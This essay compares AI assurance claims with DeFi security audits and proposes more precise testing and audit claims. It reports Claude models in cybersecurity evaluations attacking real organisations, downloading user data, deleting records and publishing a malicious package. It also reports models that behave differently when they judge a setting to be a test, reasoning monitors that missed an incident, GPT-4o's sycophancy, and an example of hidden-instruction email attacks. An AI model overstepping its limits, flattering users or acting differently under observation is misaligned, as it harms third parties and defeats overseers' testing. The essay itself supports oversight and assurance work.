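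OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was live. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Even a few days' exposure mattered, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users got the update under the same product name and without advance announcement, much as users of a proxy contract get new code at the same address. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release, to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to announce even subtle updates.

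### Settings and discounted evidence: Claude on the real internet

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems, usually in an environment without internet access. The model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. In tests built by an outside firm, Irregular, Claude's instructions were that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

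In seven test runs, four Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems. One, Opus 4.7, attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

The test logs recorded all of this, but Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of them. It found the first three incidents in July 2026, a day after it began a wider review prompted by a similar disclosure from OpenAI. Two of the affected organizations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third.

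That review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. It left out another set of runs that also had access, and so missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found the incident in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. A search of about 481 million records then found no other case as serious. The first review had the same weakness as an audit with the wrong file list, because checking many runs could not reveal incidents in the runs it left out.

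In its July report, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told that everything was simulated, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September because it relied on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

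By then the researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic infers that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and was also reckless.

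The reruns undermined another reassuring point in the July report. The newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped when it realized its target was real, and Anthropic had suggested that more advanced models might respond better. In most reruns, the same model continued the attack.

Anthropic still believes that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents. That is very likely true of these four, but sealing the environment would not have corrected the models' behavior. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet when the testers had deliberately given it access.

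A model's misjudgment of whether its surroundings are real has no counterpart in DeFi. In the KelpDAO theft, the verifier approved a false transfer because all its data were false. Claude's instructions contained a false statement, but Claude also discounted plenty of true evidence from the systems it reached. A smart contract doesn't weigh evidence this way. Given the same inputs and stored data, it behaves the same on a test copy as on the live blockchain, so a team can try an upgrade on the copy and rely on the result.

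Developers can't rely on tests of a model to the same extent, because it may act differently if it identifies its environment as a simulation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do on real systems.

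Anthropic's earlier release tests had not indicated misconduct this serious. None had included a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them, like the model, to classify everything as simulated.

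Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time. They also have to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, whereas the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to think the real internet is simulated.

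## What an assurance claim about a deployed AI system should state

Calling an AI product "independently tested before release" is much like calling a DeFi protocol "audited". Even if the claim is true, a customer can't learn from it what the testers looked for, which version they tested, or whether the product has changed since. DeFi users often had to work out these details after the funds were lost. An AI developer could state most of them in advance on a single page.

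### Rewriting "independently tested before release"

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads customers' email and sends replies. A stranger might send an email with hidden instructions to, for example, forward the customer's bank statements, and the assistant might obey. The company hires an outside firm to test for this. The table uses invented details to show what the company could publish instead of the short phrase, and gives a DeFi case that shows why each part matters.

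| Part of the claim | What the company could publish | DeFi case |
|---|---|---|
| Property and result | In 3,000 test emails with hidden instructions, the assistant never sent customer data to an address the customer had not approved | Certora proved two properties of Balancer's pools, but neither protected the value of a share |
| Model version | Build 4.1, with a hash that the testers recorded | Only 18.6% of Nomad's message-checking file matched the audited code |
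| Surrounding software and settings | Standing instructions of 1 October, outgoing-mail filter on, access to email but not to stored files | Kelp's bridge required only one verifier |
| Exclusions | Attachments, languages other than English, and attackers who adjust their emails after seeing what fails | OpenZeppelin's audit of Optimism left out the software that later let anyone create ether |
| Date | 5 to 16 October 2026 | Team Finance lost $14.5 million through a function added after its audit |
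| Open findings | The assistant twice put private data in a draft but did not send it, and the company has not fixed this | BetterBank lost $5 million to a reported flaw that it had only partly fixed |
| Changes that void the claim | A new model, new instructions, a change to the filter, access to more data, or a successful attack | Balancer's developers wrote down when their rounding was safe, then broke that condition |

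The company should also name the testers and explain who paid them, what they could see, and whether the company could change their report.

The result has to include the number of tests because a language model can respond differently to the same email each time. If the assistant failed on 0.1% of such emails, the chance of passing all 3,000 independent tests would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result makes a failure rate above 0.1% unlikely, but a lower rate is still quite possible. If customers receive 100,000 of these emails a year, a rate of 0.05% would mean 50 leaks. The calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble the test emails. A determined attacker will keep changing the email until it works, so the third exclusion is probably the most serious.

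The longer claim is less impressive than the short phrase, and its exclusions hint to attackers where to look. Asymptotic kept its specifications private for a similar reason. The AI company could limit the details of each exclusion to its testers and large customers, but every customer needs the headings. A German firm, for example, would want to know that the testers wrote only in English.

Somebody also has to check whether the claim is still valid. Balancer stated its condition in a comment, which no tool enforced. The email company could have its release software compare the model, instructions and filter settings with those in the claim, and take the claim off the website if they differ. A person would still have to watch for changes the software can't detect, such as a newly published attack method.

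The phrase "before release" also limits an assurance claim. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before launch, when the developer may already have been using earlier versions internally for months. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to Apollo, tests of a final version could not have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants developers to let evaluators work inside their companies and has been preparing to do so itself, but the example supports the argument.

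### Deciding what counts as the system

The third row of the table is the hardest to complete, because the company has to decide where the system ends. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) worry that AI developers draw this boundary too narrowly. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies airplanes, engines and propellers but never software by itself, because the danger depends on what the software controls. Similarly, a model is less dangerous if it can only draft emails than if it can also send them.

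In aviation, engineers first describe the environment the system will operate in, decide what the system must do, and look for ways it could cause harm. They then write safety requirements and check that these address every hazard they found. They specify, build and verify the system only after these steps, and then argue that the whole is safe. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. They trace the failures behind these accidents to the earlier steps. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the process had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor.

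Kelp's bridge also depended on one source of information, and its contracts worked as written. But DeFi developers can't assume they verify their code as well as the aviation industry does, since Aftermath and Cetus lost money through ordinary coding mistakes.

Developers of general-purpose models don't know what customers will build with them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application has to do the early steps. That could leave a gap in responsibility between the two companies, as it did between LayerZero and Kelp. It would help if the model's developer stated what it tested and what it assumed about the application, and the application's builder made a linked claim explaining how it meets those assumptions. For example, if the developer tested the model only with a mail filter, a builder who leaves the filter out can't rely on the result.

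When engineers can't be confident in one component, they can limit the harm it can do by adding a simpler one, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard. For the email assistant, the guard could be a short program outside the model that blocks every message to an unapproved address. Its developers could test it thoroughly, or even prove that it follows this rule, without understanding the model. The researchers found no discussion of such designs in the company and government safety frameworks they examined, which relied on testing and adjusting the model. That criticism is now somewhat dated, since Anthropic runs monitors that block harmful actions as they happen.

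### Assurance levels and findings that lapse

A customer also needs to know how far the testers had to take the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. The levels cover "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

At level 1, which the researchers consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly assess one system. At level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the company. Level 3 auditors would take still less for granted. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The researchers recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.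 They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

Such a scale would improve on a yes-or-no label, but "level 2" could easily become a slogan, as "audited" did. A level describes only how deeply the auditors looked, so customers would still need to know which property they examined and what they excluded. For example, a level 2 audit of the email assistant's accuracy would give no assurance about how it handles hidden instructions.

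Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and want those findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. They warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". Auditors would review slow-changing things, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals, and return after a major release or serious incident. Software would monitor settings and other things that change quickly. Even ERC-7512, the draft standard for recording audits on a blockchain, doesn't make an entry lapse when a team replaces the audited code.

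It is hard to decide which changes matter. If every edit to a model's instructions voided its test results, a company that edits them weekly would almost never have a valid claim. But if the company decides, it may be too lenient with itself. Balancer told ABDK that nothing meaningful had changed since its earlier audits. A sensible compromise is for the auditors to list the important changes before testing starts and choose a short set of tests for the company to rerun after any smaller change.

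Some of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. The paper does propose safeguards against conflicts of interest, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors.

### Safety cases

A safety case explains why a test is good enough, which a list of facts about the test doesn't do. It is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

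For the email assistant, the main claim might be that hidden instructions can't make it leak a customer's data. The argument could be that data leaves only in outgoing messages, that every outgoing message goes through the filter, and that the filter blocks unapproved addresses. The company would provide evidence for each step. With the argument written out, a reviewer might notice that the assistant can also answer calendar invitations, and that these replies would send text to a stranger without passing through the filter. The 3,000 test emails might not have included an invitation.

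Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases leave out much of the method they are named after. They mainly object that most of these cases justify a release after development has finished, largely by showing that tests found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers also cite design decisions that reduced the danger, and they keep updating the argument until the system retires. Feakins and colleagues also criticize a published template that supports the claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument, so a reader can't judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

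Their examples come mostly from research papers, so they don't show how well any company has written its own safety case. They also acknowledge that some of these papers mention earlier stages of development. But the basic complaint is fair, and DeFi illustrates it well. Euler had ten audits with no finding above low risk, but these were not an argument that every function kept accounts healthy. Writing that argument would have meant going through the functions one by one, including the one for donations.

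Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing. Cotra, who works with METR but writes in a personal capacity, finds companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of advanced AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure that risk. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence. Other developers could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies.

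This objection is strong against a broad claim such as "our models will remain under human control", but much weaker for the email assistant, where a tester can count the messages sent to unapproved addresses. A developer that can't define a property well enough to test it should publish its evidence and avoid the word "verified".

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six METR staff have this access and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic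 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. It also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to tell readers this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

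A UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Brundage and colleagues recommend sharing unredacted reports with a company's board and executives and, in some cases, with regulators. That would allow some checking without giving competitors the information, though the public would still have to trust whoever read the full version.

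METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show why precise claims are useful. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research was very low. In its original review, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion, but did not necessarily reject it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. METR could agree with one claim and question the other because they were separate and applied to models on a specific date.

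On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the means of controlling them or their successors. The team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and check whether a model's written reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, including how well they detect deception and reward hacking. A good result from Transluce's review would support confidence in those tests but would not by itself show that a model is safe.

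Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable even if no other findings are published, because readers can still learn what the evaluators were not allowed to examine.

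OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the promise remains unmet. Access limited to an agreed subject for a few weeks or months is less than most employees have. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen access later.

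Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

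Assessors face pressures besides money. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relations with companies affected how it ran an earlier pilot. It offered participants a "silent exit", objected to relatively few redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering point that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. If a silent exit lets a company withdraw without public notice, readers will see reports only from the companies that stayed, just as DeFi readers see only the audits that were published.

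### The White House deadlines

Six companies have also made voluntary commitments to the US government: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026 and agreed to dates for carrying it out on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

| What each company is to do | Due |
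|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

As of 6 December, the auditors had no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore truthfully announce on 1 January that it has an external safety auditor, even if the auditor has not examined anything.

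The companies also have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, which could be useful if the auditors get to criticize the drafts. But if each company writes its standards alone, its auditor may only be able to confirm that the company follows its own rules. Certora's report on Silo had a similar limit.

The planned controls also need more specific wording. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the aim that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor can't test this without knowing what the company expects. The company could instead require that a model connect only to systems on a written list, and that any other connection attempt be blocked and reported to a named person.

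### How far the comparison with DeFi holds

The comparison with AI is weakest where DeFi can offer certainty. Aftermath's code accepted a negative fee every time, so one test could reveal the fault and another could confirm the repair. A model may fail once in thousands of attempts, and training it to stop may change its behavior elsewhere. Nobody can write a complete specification for "helpful" or "honest". DeFi specifications also have gaps, but "every token on this chain has a locked token behind it" is a short rule that software can check. A developer can realistically prove such rules only for the ordinary software around a model, such as its mail filter, permissions and spending limits.

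DeFi users can also check much more for themselves, including whether a contract matches the audited version. Most AI customers can't do this because the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are private. A published hash of the weights is useful only if someone independent can compare it with the running model. Embedded evaluators could do this regularly while revealing very little to competitors. They also need access to the logs that show how the model behaves with real users, which are mostly private.

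Test results are also less reliable for AI, since a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. The company could supplement the email assistant's 3,000 test emails with a review of real messages, sampled with customers' permission. If the assistant does worse on real attacks than in the tests, the company should withdraw the claim, even if the software hasn't changed.

AI developers can undo a faulty deployment more easily than DeFi developers can. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, while Balancer could no longer pause its V5 pools. But a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded or a bank statement that the assistant has already sent. Because developers can change a model quickly, test results also go out of date sooner.

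The DeFi lessons about scope and settings apply to AI with little change. Most of the attacks on audited projects in the first half of 2026 came through something outside the audits, and auditors could say what they had left out without a perfect specification. Likewise, before the first run of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, an engineer could have tried to open an outside web page from the test environment and would have found that the connection worked, even though nobody can fully predict what Claude will do if it reaches the internet.
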